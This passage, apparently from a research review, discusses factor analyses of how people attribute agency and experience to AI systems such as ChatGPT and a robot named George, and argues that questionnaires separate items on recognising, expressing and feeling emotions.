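The two components explained 64% of the variance. This isn't directly comparable with the 97% reported by Gray and colleagues, because they analysed differences between characters rather than between people rating one system. The dimensions that separate a baby from God need not be the ones on which people disagree about ChatGPT, so finding them in both kinds of data is encouraging. But the researchers had chosen ten states to represent each dimension, which made two components likely and a third unlikely.

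In their first experiment, Wieringa and colleagues found three groups of capacities in ratings of George the robot: experience, agency, and a mixture of morality and understanding emotions. They got the usual two groups only when they set the analysis to produce two. In the second experiment, the analysis produced two groups without this setting.

The ability to recognise emotions may be disturbing the pattern. Gray and colleagues had found that it belonged with agency. In humans, recognising emotions and having them go together, but a respondent may think that a chatbot notices sadness very well and has never felt any. In the conjoint experiment, recognising emotions and expressing them each separately made people more likely to say that harming a being would be worse. Questionnaires about AI should therefore have separate items for recognising, expressing and feeling emotions, and researchers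 should check where each item belongs before averaging it into a score for agency or experience.
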